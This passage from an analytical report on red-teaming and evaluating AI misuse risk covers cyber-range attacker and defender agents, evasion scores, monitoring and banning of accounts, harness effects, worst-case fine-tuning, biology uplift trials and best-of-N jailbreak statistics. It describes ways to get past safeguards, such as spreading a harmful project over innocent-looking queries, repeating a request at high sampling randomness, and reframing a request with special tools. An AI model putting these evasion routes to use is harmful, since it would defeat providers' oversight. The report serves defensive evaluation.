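|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT28 | 30 min | 6 | 8 min | 12 |
| APT29 | 2 h | 3 | 35 min | 6 |
| APT41 | 21 min | 4 | Never | 11 |
| APT44 | 49 min | 2 | 2 h | 10 |
| Lazarus | Never | 8 | Never | 10 |

The defenders suffered their worst defeat after their fastest detection. Balassone and colleagues think preparation, especially changing the factory passwords on security tools before the attack, mattered much more than speed. In eight of the ten runs on the company network, the attacker took over Velociraptor, the software the defenders used to manage their machines, and commands sent through it looked like routine administration. The researchers attribute the defenders' better results on the military network mainly to its internal barriers.

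These experiments therefore measured preparation at least as much as response. The defender had half an hour to prepare for an attack it knew was coming, and few security teams get that kind of warning. To separate the two effects, a tester could compare a defender that prepares the network and then stops with one that arrives at the same time as the attacker and can only respond. The tester should repeat each condition several times, because a defender getting locked out can decide the result of a single run.

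### Whether models can stay hidden

Irregular tests evasion, the ability to avoid detection by existing security and monitoring tools, separately from other hacking skills. GPT-6 Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at multi-stage attacks but no better at evasion.

| Average success rate | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
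| Evasion | 51% | 52% |
| Multi-stage attacks | 27% | 59% |

In Irregular's earlier *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the same model scored 56 percent on evasion and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, scored 54 percent. A model's score can evidently shift by five points from one assessment to the next, so the one-point difference in the table is not meaningful. The first three rows also share only 22 challenges, so few of them test evasion. Still, three successive models have scored a little over half on evasion.

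If models keep getting better at breaking in but not at hiding, tests without defenders will increasingly exaggerate the danger to well-monitored networks. Speed could partly make up for poor evasion, because an attacker that finishes before anyone responds doesn't need to hide.

Another approach is to score success and stealth together. *StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) does this with 14 tasks based on mistakes that AI agents made while looking for flaws in real companies' systems. One agent found a secret key and put it in a file it uploaded to the target, which left the key in the server's logs. Each task can be solved carefully or recklessly. Eight models tried each task five times, and three other language models voted on whether each run was stealthy. No model was both successful and stealthy in more than 54 percent of its runs.

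The prompt in StealthBench didn't mention stealth, so the scores reflect how the models behave by default more than how stealthy they can be. A real attacker would ask for stealth, although asking didn't make Opus 4.6 quiet in Dynamic Cyber Ranges. Some of the mistakes, such as deleting a company's data to prove that it was possible, would also matter more to a hired tester than to a criminal. A language model's rating of a run as noisy isn't evidence that a company's monitoring would have caught it.

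Testers can check that more directly, even on a range with no defenders, by running ordinary monitoring software in the background and counting its alerts. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) proposes measuring which of its agents' actions would set off alerts. The records of those agents already contain behaviour that standard tools look for, such as attempts to access the part of Windows that holds login details. This method shows when the first alert occurs, but not whether anyone would have acted on it.

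### What a flagged query costs

Researchers have usually measured the efficiency of a black-box attack by its total number of queries. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argued that queries the system flags as bad should count for more, because the system can respond by slowing down or suspending the account. They redesigned existing attacks to send between 1.5 and 7.3 times fewer flagged queries, though some of the new attacks needed many more queries overall.

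The improved attacks may still be too easy to detect. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) points out that they send a few hundred flagged queries, more than enough to alert defenders. The fraudster targeting the hypothetical bank would run out of accounts after 30 declined payments.

Unflagged queries aren't free either. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that stealthy attacks can send millions of them for every hundred flagged ones, and counts both:

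total cost = flagged queries × cost of each + unflagged queries × cost of each.

Which attack is cheaper depends on how much the attacker loses when a query is flagged. Suppose an unflagged query costs a tenth of a cent. A noisy attack sends 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged queries, and a stealthy one sends 200 flagged and 2 million unflagged. If each flagged query costs the attacker $5 in lost accounts, the noisy attack costs $5,001 and the stealthy one $3,000. If replacement accounts are cheaper and a flagged query costs only $1, the noisy attack costs $1,001 and the stealthy one $2,200. A tester therefore needs to find out what accounts cost before deciding which attack to use.

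### Monitoring accounts and banning them

A language model provider can look for suspicious patterns across a user's queries. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching for prompts that closely resemble ones the system has already refused, a strong sign that the user is looking for wording the system will accept. It also recommends tracking sudden changes in what a user seems to want.

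A user who spreads a harmful project over many innocent-looking questions is harder to catch. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a monitor that stores up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and has a language model judge them together. Its score is how often it would rate a random harmful case as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. Judging users instead of single prompts raised the score from 0.71 to 0.86 with a large model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a small one. The monitor produced many more false alarms when harmful users also sent many harmless queries, and it works only if the provider can trace the queries to one user.

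False alarms limit what a provider can do about a suspicious account. Suppose 100 of a service's million users are malicious, and a monitor catches 80 of them but also flags 1 percent of the honest users. The monitor then flags about 10,000 honest users, so fewer than one in 100 flagged accounts is malicious, and the provider can't reasonably ban them all. OpenAI applies milder measures to accounts it considers higher risk. Its models refuse a wider range of cyber requests from those accounts, and its monitoring takes in more context. A red team that opens a fresh account for every attempt will never encounter such measures, so its success rate will overstate what an attacker with only a few accounts could achieve.

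Bans are awkward to include in a test, because a red team that keeps losing its accounts has less time to look for jailbreaks. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, suggest a way around this. The developer leaves the accounts open but tells the red-teamers whenever it would have banned them, and adds a penalty to the time they have spent. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, relying on expert judgement for methods that would be illegal to try. The attacker's total time is then

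time spent working + number of bans × time to get a new account.

In a hypothetical example, an attacker who works for ten hours and loses eight hours to each of six bans needs 58 hours, mostly because of the bans. This calculation treats a ban only as a delay. But the safeguards that Clymer and colleagues describe include reporting the worst cases to the police, and an attacker who fears this might give up after one ban. To simulate such an attacker, the tester should end the attempt at the first ban.

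### Targets that nobody is watching

Adding defenders makes a test less realistic for the many organisations that have nobody watching their networks. A small firm whose only IT person goes home at five would learn little from an attack that a round-the-clock security team had stopped. Criminals who don't care whom they rob can also seek out firms like this. Even having a defender doesn't guarantee much, as the alias2-mini results on the company network show.

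The objection doesn't hold for a bank with a security team, or for an attacker who needs to get into a particular well-guarded organisation. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI planned to add real-time response to future simulations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. Even an unwatched network may have automatic protections, such as antivirus software or a limit on login attempts, and a test meant to represent that network needs to keep them on.

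If a tester doesn't know whether victims with defenders or victims without them matter more, they should run the attack both ways and publish the two results separately, because an average wouldn't describe either kind of victim.

### What to record

Four records show how far detection limited an attack. The examples come from the two runs in which Opus 4.6 defended the CYBER RANGES networks.

| Record | Company network | Military network |
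|---|---|---|
| Alerts raised | 6,192, from password guessing | 4,157, from scanning |
| Time from the attacker's first action to detection | About 2 h | 32 min |
| Time from detection to a response that stopped the attack | Never stopped | 16 min |
| Damage done before that response | 6 machines compromised | None |

The same records work for other kinds of attack. For a sticker on a stop sign, detection might be a driver noticing it, and the response might be the driver braking or the road authority replacing the sign.

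The tester should note when each piece of damage happened, so that readers can substitute their own response times. In the follow-up study, the agent imitating Lazarus took over the whole company network in 84 minutes. A security team that needs two hours to respond would have been too late even if it had detected the first scan immediately.

Running the defenders for a few days without an attack shows how many false alarms they raise, and so how likely they are to overlook a real one. The test report should also mention whether the defenders knew about the test, as the university's IT staff did in the ARTEMIS contest, because forewarned defenders' response times are a poor guide to how quickly they would respond in an ordinary week.

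## Matching the attacker's skill, tools and access to the model

A test with a realistic network and alert defenders can still mislead if its attacker is much weaker or stronger than real attackers. When the attacker is a language model, or a person using one, its strength depends on the model, the prompts, the harness, the number of attempts, the safeguards and the person's skill.

### How a weak test hides a capability

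Shortcuts in a test multiply. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a model with a good prompt and suitable tools completes a certain hack in 20 percent of attempts. A clumsy prompt makes the model refuse half the time, which lowers the rate to 10 percent. If the model also can't run its code and read the error messages, perhaps only a fifth of those successes remain, or 2 percent of attempts. A tester who stops after five attempts sees at least one success with probability

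1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.10.

Nine times out of ten, this tester will report that the model can't do the task, but an attacker with the good prompt, the tools and fifty attempts will almost certainly succeed.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows how much the harness alone can improve a model's results. On SWE-bench, a public set of software engineering tasks, AISI compared the strongest models in a minimal harness with the strongest models in the best harness built by outsiders. The difference was largest in late 2024, when the better harness raised the average success rate by almost 40 percent. New models in the minimal harness have not matched the previous generation's best agent, so a tester who uses only a minimal harness may notice a dangerous ability a generation late. The difference had shrunk by 2025, but AISI couldn't tell whether harnesses had become less important or the tasks had become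 too easy to show their effect.

### A ranking that ignored the harness

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) ranks 18 American and Chinese models by hacking ability. The American consulting firm gave each model an attacking machine, where it typed commands one at a time, with no menu of tools or other supporting software. Half of a model's score reflects how well it found flaws in compiled software, and the other half how far it got into a company-style network, both with and without a stolen employee login. The table shows the top four models and the one in fifteenth place.

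| Rank | Model | Finding flaws | Intrusion | Overall | Furthest stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Mythos | 74 | 86 | 80 | Control of the network |
| 2 | Grok-4.5 | 43 | 55 | 49 | Control of the network |
| 3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 39 | 53 | 46 | Moving between machines |
| 4 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 20 | 56 | 38 | Control of the network |
| 15 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 27 | 13 | Initial access |

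Only Claude Mythos took control of the network without the stolen login. Booz Allen then put Claude Sonnet in an attack harness and reports that it "rivaled Claude Mythos' performance". *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* (Constantin, 2026) identifies this Sonnet model as the one in fifteenth place.

This result is important if it holds up, but Booz Allen provides little evidence for it. It describes the harness only as fairly simple and doesn't report the number of runs, Sonnet's score in the harness, or which half of that score improved. If the harness raised Sonnet's intrusion score to 86 but left its flaw-finding score at 0, Sonnet's overall score would be 43, enough for fourth place but far below Mythos. Booz Allen also doesn't report how Mythos did in the same harness, which might have raised Mythos's score too and widened the gap again.

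The firm also has a commercial interest in the findings, because it sells cyber defences. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided* notes that the firm has added a new product, Vellox Labs Guile, to its range. Booz Allen states that its methods for countering AI attackers cut the attackers' success by more than 95 percent, again without describing the test. Customers are more likely to buy such defences if they believe cheap software can make an ordinary model as dangerous as the best one. AISI's results on SWE-bench are independent evidence that harnesses help, but not that they help this much.

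Few attackers would use a model without a harness, so testing bare models under identical conditions is a poor way to estimate what an attacker could do, though it is a reasonable way to compare models. To imitate an amateur, a tester could use the best harness that anyone can download. To imitate a criminal gang, the tester should also spend a few weeks adapting that harness to the model and the target.

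The harness can also affect whether a model agrees to help. Booz Allen found that a model may refuse an attack in one setting but carry it out when given specialised tools or a different framing. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a similar effect in biology, where the software around a model can enable help that the model alone would restrict. A tester who measures refusals in a chat window and the model's hacking skill in a harness can't safely combine the two results.

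### Which version of the model the attacker has

Developers often have several versions of the same model, and an attacker may be able to get only some of them. Red-teaming each version tests what an attacker with access to that version could do.

| Version tested | Who could have it | Question the result answers |
|---|---|---|
| Public model with safeguards on | Anyone with an account | What can a customer get from the service today? |
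| Public model after a jailbreak | Someone who can find a jailbreak or copy one | How much work do the safeguards add? |
| Open-weight model, altered so that it doesn't refuse | Anyone who can download and run it | What can people do with the model once copies are in circulation? |
| Special version for approved users | A vetted customer, or someone who takes over their account | What happens if the vetting fails? |
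| Closed model without safeguards | The developer's staff, or a thief | What could the model do if every safeguard failed? |

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. The developer can't monitor how people use their copies or ban anyone from using them.

Mixing up these versions can make a ranking misleading. When Booz Allen (2026) updated its index on 28 October, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused to carry out attacks because the firm had no privileged account with their developers. A low intrusion score for these models reflects the tester's access as well as the models' ability. Models that refused attacks still helped look for software flaws, so their safeguards blocked only part of an attacker's work.

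A criminal without privileged access might do better with GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese model that people can run on their own computers, than with a stronger model that refuses to help. GLM-5.3-Flash came seventh overall, with an intrusion score of 70 compared with 86 for the best American model.

Safeguards can also be worth testing on their own, by measuring how long an expert needs to defeat them. AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that the expert time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose 40-fold, from minutes to several hours. Several hours is still little work for a team of skilled attackers. AISI also found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested.

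The 40-fold figure applies to one pair of models and one kind of misuse, and AISI stresses that safeguards vary greatly between models. The figure also measures only how long experts took to discover a jailbreak. Someone less skilled might never find one but could copy a published one in minutes. Safeguard testers should therefore record both how long a jailbreak took to find and how long it keeps working after the developer learns about it.

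### Fine-tuning for the worst case

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on chosen examples or tasks. Anyone with an open-weight model, some expertise and enough computing power can do it, so a test of the released version may understate what attackers could eventually achieve.

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, a team there tried to make it as dangerous as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the work. The team assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training data and at least a million dollars for computing, who could do a lot of extra training on such a model but couldn't build one from scratch. They trained a version that almost never refused, then trained it further in biology and, separately, in hacking. They compared the results with those of other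 open-weight models and of o3, OpenAI's strong closed model at the time.

The released gpt-oss scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. The altered version scored above the human experts' baseline of about 20 percent, so a tester who looked only at the released version would have learned nothing about what the model knew. The altered version still did worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

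The altered model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the others. On four tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, another open-weight model. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding web browsing. People have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models, so an attacker with far less than a million dollars could probably get some of the same benefit.

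The extra training made little difference in hacking. The original gpt-oss already complied with every request in the hacking tests, and browsing rarely helped. The model struggled mainly with more general problems, such as managing its time badly and giving up too soon. It couldn't complete any of the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking puzzle to solve 75 percent of them. An attacker might manage that many attempts when examining software on their own computer, but on a live network the failures would probably give them away.

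These tests gave the imagined attacker OpenAI's own training software, which an outsider would not have. But the harness was simple, the training data was limited, and the team didn't restore the hazardous biology that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they might not have reached the model's maximum capability, so the result is a serious attempt at an upper bound that a determined attacker might still exceed.

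The team also didn't fine-tune the other open-weight models. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, which was the safer error for a developer deciding whether to release it. The team concluded that the release would add little to the existing risk. But if every developer compares a new model only with the last one released, small increases can add up to a large one. Wallace and colleagues recognise this and recommend considering the total risk as well.

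### The EU's rule on elicitation

Developers that follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI accept a rule about how strong their tests must be. The Code, which the European Commission released in July 2025, is voluntary, and CSET describes it as a tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the developers that sign it must use elicitation that

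- is at least state of the art, and minimises both under-elicitation and the risk that the model deceives its testers
- matches the capabilities of the people who might misuse the model
- matches the way the developer expects people to use the model.

Developers can adjust the computing power, tools, harness, prompts and fine-tuning to meet these requirements.

State-of-the-art elicitation is also realistic if the feared attacker is a foreign intelligence service. If the attacker is a lone novice, a state-of-the-art test assumes skills they don't have, while a test that matches their skills falls short of the state of the art. The developer can meet both requirements by running two tests. An upper-bound test uses the best elicitation available, and a representative test gives novices the model and measures how much it helps them.

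### How an uplift trial works

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published uplift trial in a physical laboratory. Active Site, a non-profit research group in Massachusetts, ran the trial in the summer of 2025, using harmless materials to test whether models helped novices with work similar to making a virus from its genetic sequence.

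1. **Recruitment.** The researchers recruited 153 adults around Boston with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological science. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models.
2. **Random assignment.** A computer randomly put 77 people in the model group and 76 in the internet group. This made it unlikely that one group would start with much more talent or motivation than the other.
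3. **Control group.** The internet group could use search engines, online textbooks and YouTube, and could read forums but not post on them. The network blocked language models, including AI summaries in search results. The model group had the same resources plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests.
4. **Task.** For eight weeks, participants worked alone in a real laboratory for four hours a day. They had five tasks, including growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions apart from safety training, and participants had to choose the right materials themselves.
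5. **Outcome.** Before the trial, the researchers chose their main measure, which was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

The control group is essential because some people succeed without a model. In this trial, 55.3 percent of the internet group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard. If the researchers had tested only people with models, they might have credited the models with all of the successes.

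The choice of control also determines what the trial measures. Comparison with an internet-only group shows what a model adds to a web search. For a developer about to release a new open-weight model, a better control might be a group using the best one people can already download.

### What Active Site found

Four of the 77 people in the model group (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant.

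The models did seem to help with some of the work. In the model group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent in the internet group. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. It passed the threshold when Hong and colleagues counted only people who had attended nearly every session, but random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups are comparable once some people drop out. The model group also completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked within the tasks at a higher rate than the internet group.

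Participants had a harder time getting help with assembling DNA. The models often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and a novice has trouble spotting such mistakes. Participants also didn't always use the models well. Two-fifths of the model group never uploaded a picture to a model, though people who uploaded more pictures did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

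The conditions could have biased the result in either direction. Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory and the materials, and didn't require participants to combine the tasks into one continuous process. A real attacker would have to set up a laboratory, get the materials and combine the tasks, so the success rates in both groups are weak evidence of how many novices could make a dangerous virus. On the other hand, participants couldn't study at home or ask anyone for help, and an attacker could take longer than eight weeks.

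METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models, points out that a trial like this measures the combined effect of the model's ability and people's skill in using it. Adding a third group that uses the same models in an expert-built harness, or with regular coaching on how to question them, could help separate the two. If this group did much better, the main limit would be the users' skill, which an attacker could overcome by practising or obtaining a good harness.

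### What a trial of this size can rule out

A trial's power is the chance that it will produce a significant result if the model really has an effect of a given size. Let p₁ be the success rate without the model and p₂ the rate with it. For the usual 5 percent significance threshold and 80 percent power, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

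If 5 percent of participants succeed without the model, a trial with about 75 people per group has 80 percent power only if the model raises success to about 20 percent, or four times the baseline. Detecting a doubling, from 5 to 10 percent, with the same power would require about 430 people per group.

Active Site chose its sample size before it knew how hard the tasks were. From pilot simulations, Hong and colleagues expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the model group to complete the core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records and 47 specialists in biosecurity or virology. The survey's forecasts were lower, at 12 percent for the internet group and 27 percent for the model group. The internet and model groups both did much worse than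 either prediction, so too few participants succeeded to compare the two groups.

Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had about 36 percent power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73 percent power to detect a tripling. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the model group's success rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The internet group's rate was 6.6 percent, so the upper end would mean a success rate of about 17 percent with a model. The trial is therefore good evidence that these models didn't raise novices' success rate to 40 percent, but it doesn't rule out that they doubled the rate.

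To get more from the data, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that language models make success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes 1, which would mean no effect. They also chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a measure chosen in advance.

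A tester could avoid some of these problems by running a larger pilot first to measure how often people succeed without a model. If that rate is very low, the tester can simplify the tasks, give people longer, or choose in advance a measure that counts partial progress.

### Uplift on paper and in the laboratory

Trials that need only a computer have found larger effects. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares human trials since 2023.

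CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Two 2024 trials found no significant uplift, but a later one found uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. The trials differ too much in design for their results to show a trend.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered questions and wrote code on eight sets of biology tasks. Models raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The one exception was a long written virology task, on which novices with and without models did about equally well. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* takes the contrast with Active Site as a sign that models may help much more with digital work than with physical work. That is plausible, since a novice can submit a model's answer directly but needs manual skill to carry out its advice.

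Reports of uplift are easy to misread because they use different measures. The paper describes the novices' improvement from 5 to 17 percent as "4.16× more accurate", but 17 is only 3.4 times 5. The 4.16 is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. AISI also found that non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely". If 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean 54 percent with a model, which is only 2.7 times as likely.

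*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term, partly because the word doesn't specify what a study measured. A clear report gives the success rate in each group, from which readers can calculate either ratio.

Transformer also reports AISI's finding that novices with access to models can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Active Site's result. Some of Active Site's novices also succeeded, both with and without models, and a success rate shows uplift only when compared with a control group's.

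People with basic university training in biology may be better test subjects than novices, because they can ask better questions and recognise more of a model's mistakes, and so may benefit more from using it. METR wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, though it warns that experts are harder to recruit and that success in original research is harder to define.

### How quickly a result goes out of date

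New models come out faster than researchers can run trials. METR counts four leading models released during Active Site's trial. Participants got access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and to Claude Opus 4.1 only in the final week, so the result reflects a changing mix of models. Hong and colleagues published the result six months after the trial ended, and they warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case.

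OpenAI's fine-tuning study has aged quickly too. In 2025, Wallace and colleagues found that every model they evaluated was well below OpenAI's "High" level for hacking. A year later, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out the next level, "Critical", for its upcoming Astra model. The 2025 finding about gpt-oss can also become less reassuring, even though the downloaded parameters don't change, because attackers can put them in newer harnesses or train them with better methods.

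Rankings go out of date even faster. The first version of Booz Allen's index, in September 2026, covered 18 models. The update in late October covered 30, Claude Opus 5 took first place, and four of the top ten models were new.

METR proposes running a detailed trial about every six months to check quicker tests that developers can repeat for each new model. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, but METR expects later trials to be faster to set up. Most of the cost is fixed, so testing another model with the same participants is fairly cheap. The proposal works only if a developer can strengthen a model's safeguards after a bad result, so an open-weight model has to go through the trial before its release.

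The control group's results should stay useful for longer than the model group's. Active Site has now measured how often novices succeed with only the internet, which people had previously disagreed about. If a new trial used the same tasks and recruited similar people, researchers could compare its control group with this rate before attributing a higher success rate to better models. They should still include a new control group, because online videos and instructions also improve.

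## Setting a budget and measuring success within it

Even an attacker with the right skills, tools and model has limited accounts, money and time. A success rate means little unless the tester also reports how much of each the attack used. If a jailbreak works on a given model about once in a hundred attempts, a red team that tries it once per request will report a success rate of about 1 percent, while a team that tries it a hundred times per request will report about 63 percent.

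### Repeated attempts and the cost of a success

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

Now suppose that each attempt costs c and the attacker keeps going until one works. They pay c for the first attempt and, with probability 1 − p, are then back where they started. The expected total cost E satisfies

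E = c + (1 − p) × E, which gives E = c/p.

The chance of success within a particular attacker's budget is more useful to know than the average cost of a success alone. If an attempt costs $5 and works 2 percent of the time, a success costs $250 on average. But an attacker with $250 can afford 50 attempts, which gives a 64 percent chance of success. An attacker who keeps trying until one works has a 13 percent chance of spending more than $500.

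Both formulas assume that p is the same for every request, which it seldom is. Imagine 100 harmful requests with an average p of 10 percent. If p is 10 percent for every request, an attacker who tries each one ten times will get answers to about 65 of them. If ten requests always work and the other 90 never do, the attacker will get answers to only those ten, however often they try. A test with one attempt per request can't distinguish these cases.

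Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate how much p varies between requests and use this to predict success at larger budgets. If a tester has measured the success rate at n attempts, the predicted rate at N attempts is

1 − (1 − rate at n) × (n/N)^α.

When many requests almost never work, the exponent α is small and extra attempts raise the success rate slowly. If the success rate is 60 percent at 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the predicted rate at 1,000 attempts is 84 percent. When Feng and colleagues used results from 100 attempts to predict the rate at 1,000, their predictions were off by less than two percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

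Extrapolating much further is risky. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that any fixed exponent describes repeated attempts. In its measurements, the exponent kept changing as the number of attempts grew, with no sign of levelling off. A tester worried about an attacker who can make 100,000 attempts shouldn't rely on a curve fitted to the first hundred.

### What a published cost leaves out

*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the clearest public figures for the cost of a successful attack. An N-day is a flaw that the software's maker has already fixed but that remains on computers whose owners haven't installed the update. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to find what changed. The Anthropic researchers tested Mythos Preview on 21 recently fixed flaws in the core of Windows, with three trials for each.

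The model used 18 of the flaws to crash Windows, for roughly $2,200 in usage fees. It turned eight of them into exploits that give an ordinary user full control of the machine, for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. An attacker's cost could differ for several reasons.

- **Failures.** Dividing the total by eight gives the right average only if the $15,700 includes the trials that failed, which Xiao and colleagues don't specify. If it covered only eight successful trials, and all 63 trials cost the same, the true cost would be about $15,000 per exploit.
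- **Labour and setup.** Anthropic's staff built the test machines, prepared readable versions of the Windows files and wrote scripts to run the model's code. If an attacker had to pay an engineer $100 an hour for four weeks to do this, it would cost $16,000 and roughly double the total. The attacker could then reuse the work on next month's flaws.
- **Access.** The models ran without safeguards. Anthropic's best public model at the time, Opus 4.8, produced no complete Windows exploit even so. The $2,000 figure therefore applied only to someone who could get Mythos Preview in that form.
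- **The rest of the attack.** These exploits work only for someone who can already run programs on the victim's computer. The attacker would still have to find victims, get into their machines and avoid detection.

These omissions mostly make the attack look cheaper than it is. But the average across flaws can overstate the cost for a criminal who needs only one exploit and can choose the easiest flaw. In a separate test, the model tried 50 times to crash part of the Firefox browser through each of 18 flaws, and it succeeded every time with seven of them.

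Published times need the same care, because some are best cases. Xiao and colleagues report the time of the fastest successful trial for each flaw, and the $50 that Thesis9 quotes for Zero Energy is the cost of the fastest run, less than a third of the median. For N-days, the difference may not matter much. Microsoft's managed update service typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90 percent of a company's devices, and forces a restart on day 11. An exploit that takes three times as long as the best case could still be ready before then.

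### Comparing one attempt with 392

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ask when it makes sense to compare two attack success rates. They start with an analogy from medicine, where nobody would conclude that a new drug is better because more patients survive two years on it than survive three years on the old one. They argue that red-teamers often make this kind of comparison without noticing.

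They want testers to begin with what they call a probabilistic threat model, which has three parts:

- the success criteria, which define the responses that count as harmful, as an ideal expert would judge them
- a distribution of goals, which describes the harmful requests that the test is meant to represent and how common each kind is
- the conditions, which cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints.

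A reported success rate is an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds under the test's threat model. Comparing two rates is meaningful if the underlying probabilities are comparable and each test measures its own accurately.

Their main example of incomparable rates comes from Huang and colleagues, who reported in 2023 that their new jailbreak succeeded on 89% of requests and an established one, GCG, on 31%. Both attacks targeted Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. The new jailbreak varied the settings that control how the model chooses its words. It collected eight responses under each of 49 settings, and a scoring program picked the most harmful of the 392. GCG took 500 steps to refine a string of characters to add to the request, then collected one response.

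An attack that works 1 percent of the time has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. The new jailbreak may still be better than GCG, but comparing the two rates doesn't show that. A fairer test would count GCG as successful if any of 392 of its intermediate strings worked.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much of the new jailbreak's success came from the settings rather than from repetition. They sampled 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every setting. With a single attempt, the success rate on the 13B model stayed near 0.2 except at the most random settings. When they counted a success if any of the 49 responses was harmful, the rate rose sharply as the settings became more random. Randomness made some requests work less often, but it also gave requests that had almost never worked a small chance of working, and 49 attempts are often enough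 for such a request to work at least once.

Repeating a request many times can work about as well as a sophisticated jailbreak. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks, at about 50 attempts each, with a baseline of sending the original request once. Chouldechova and colleagues later sent the original requests 50 times each to Llama 2 7B Chat, with the randomness setting very high, and got a success rate of 0.83. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 0.88 on that model, and most had scored below 0.6. The two teams used different programs to judge success, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.88 isn't meaningful. The attack requires control over the randomness setting, which someone running an open-weight model has but a user of a chat website usually doesn't.

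The Llama 2 models date from 2023, and current models would give different rates. The argument doesn't depend on the specific rates, because success within one attempt and success within 392 attempts are different measures for any model.

The success rate also depends on whether an attacker tries different jailbreaks on the same request. Suppose that three jailbreaks each work on 20 of 100 requests, with no overlap. An attacker who uses one jailbreak for everything succeeds on 20 percent of requests, while one who tries all three on each request succeeds on 60 percent. Recent reports also use different measures. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 59 percent on multi-stage attacks and solved 20 of 22 smaller challenges at least once. Irregular labels both figures clearly, but comparing them directly would be a mistake, because the first is an average and the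 second counts a challenge as solved after a single success.

### Harmless requests and unreliable judges

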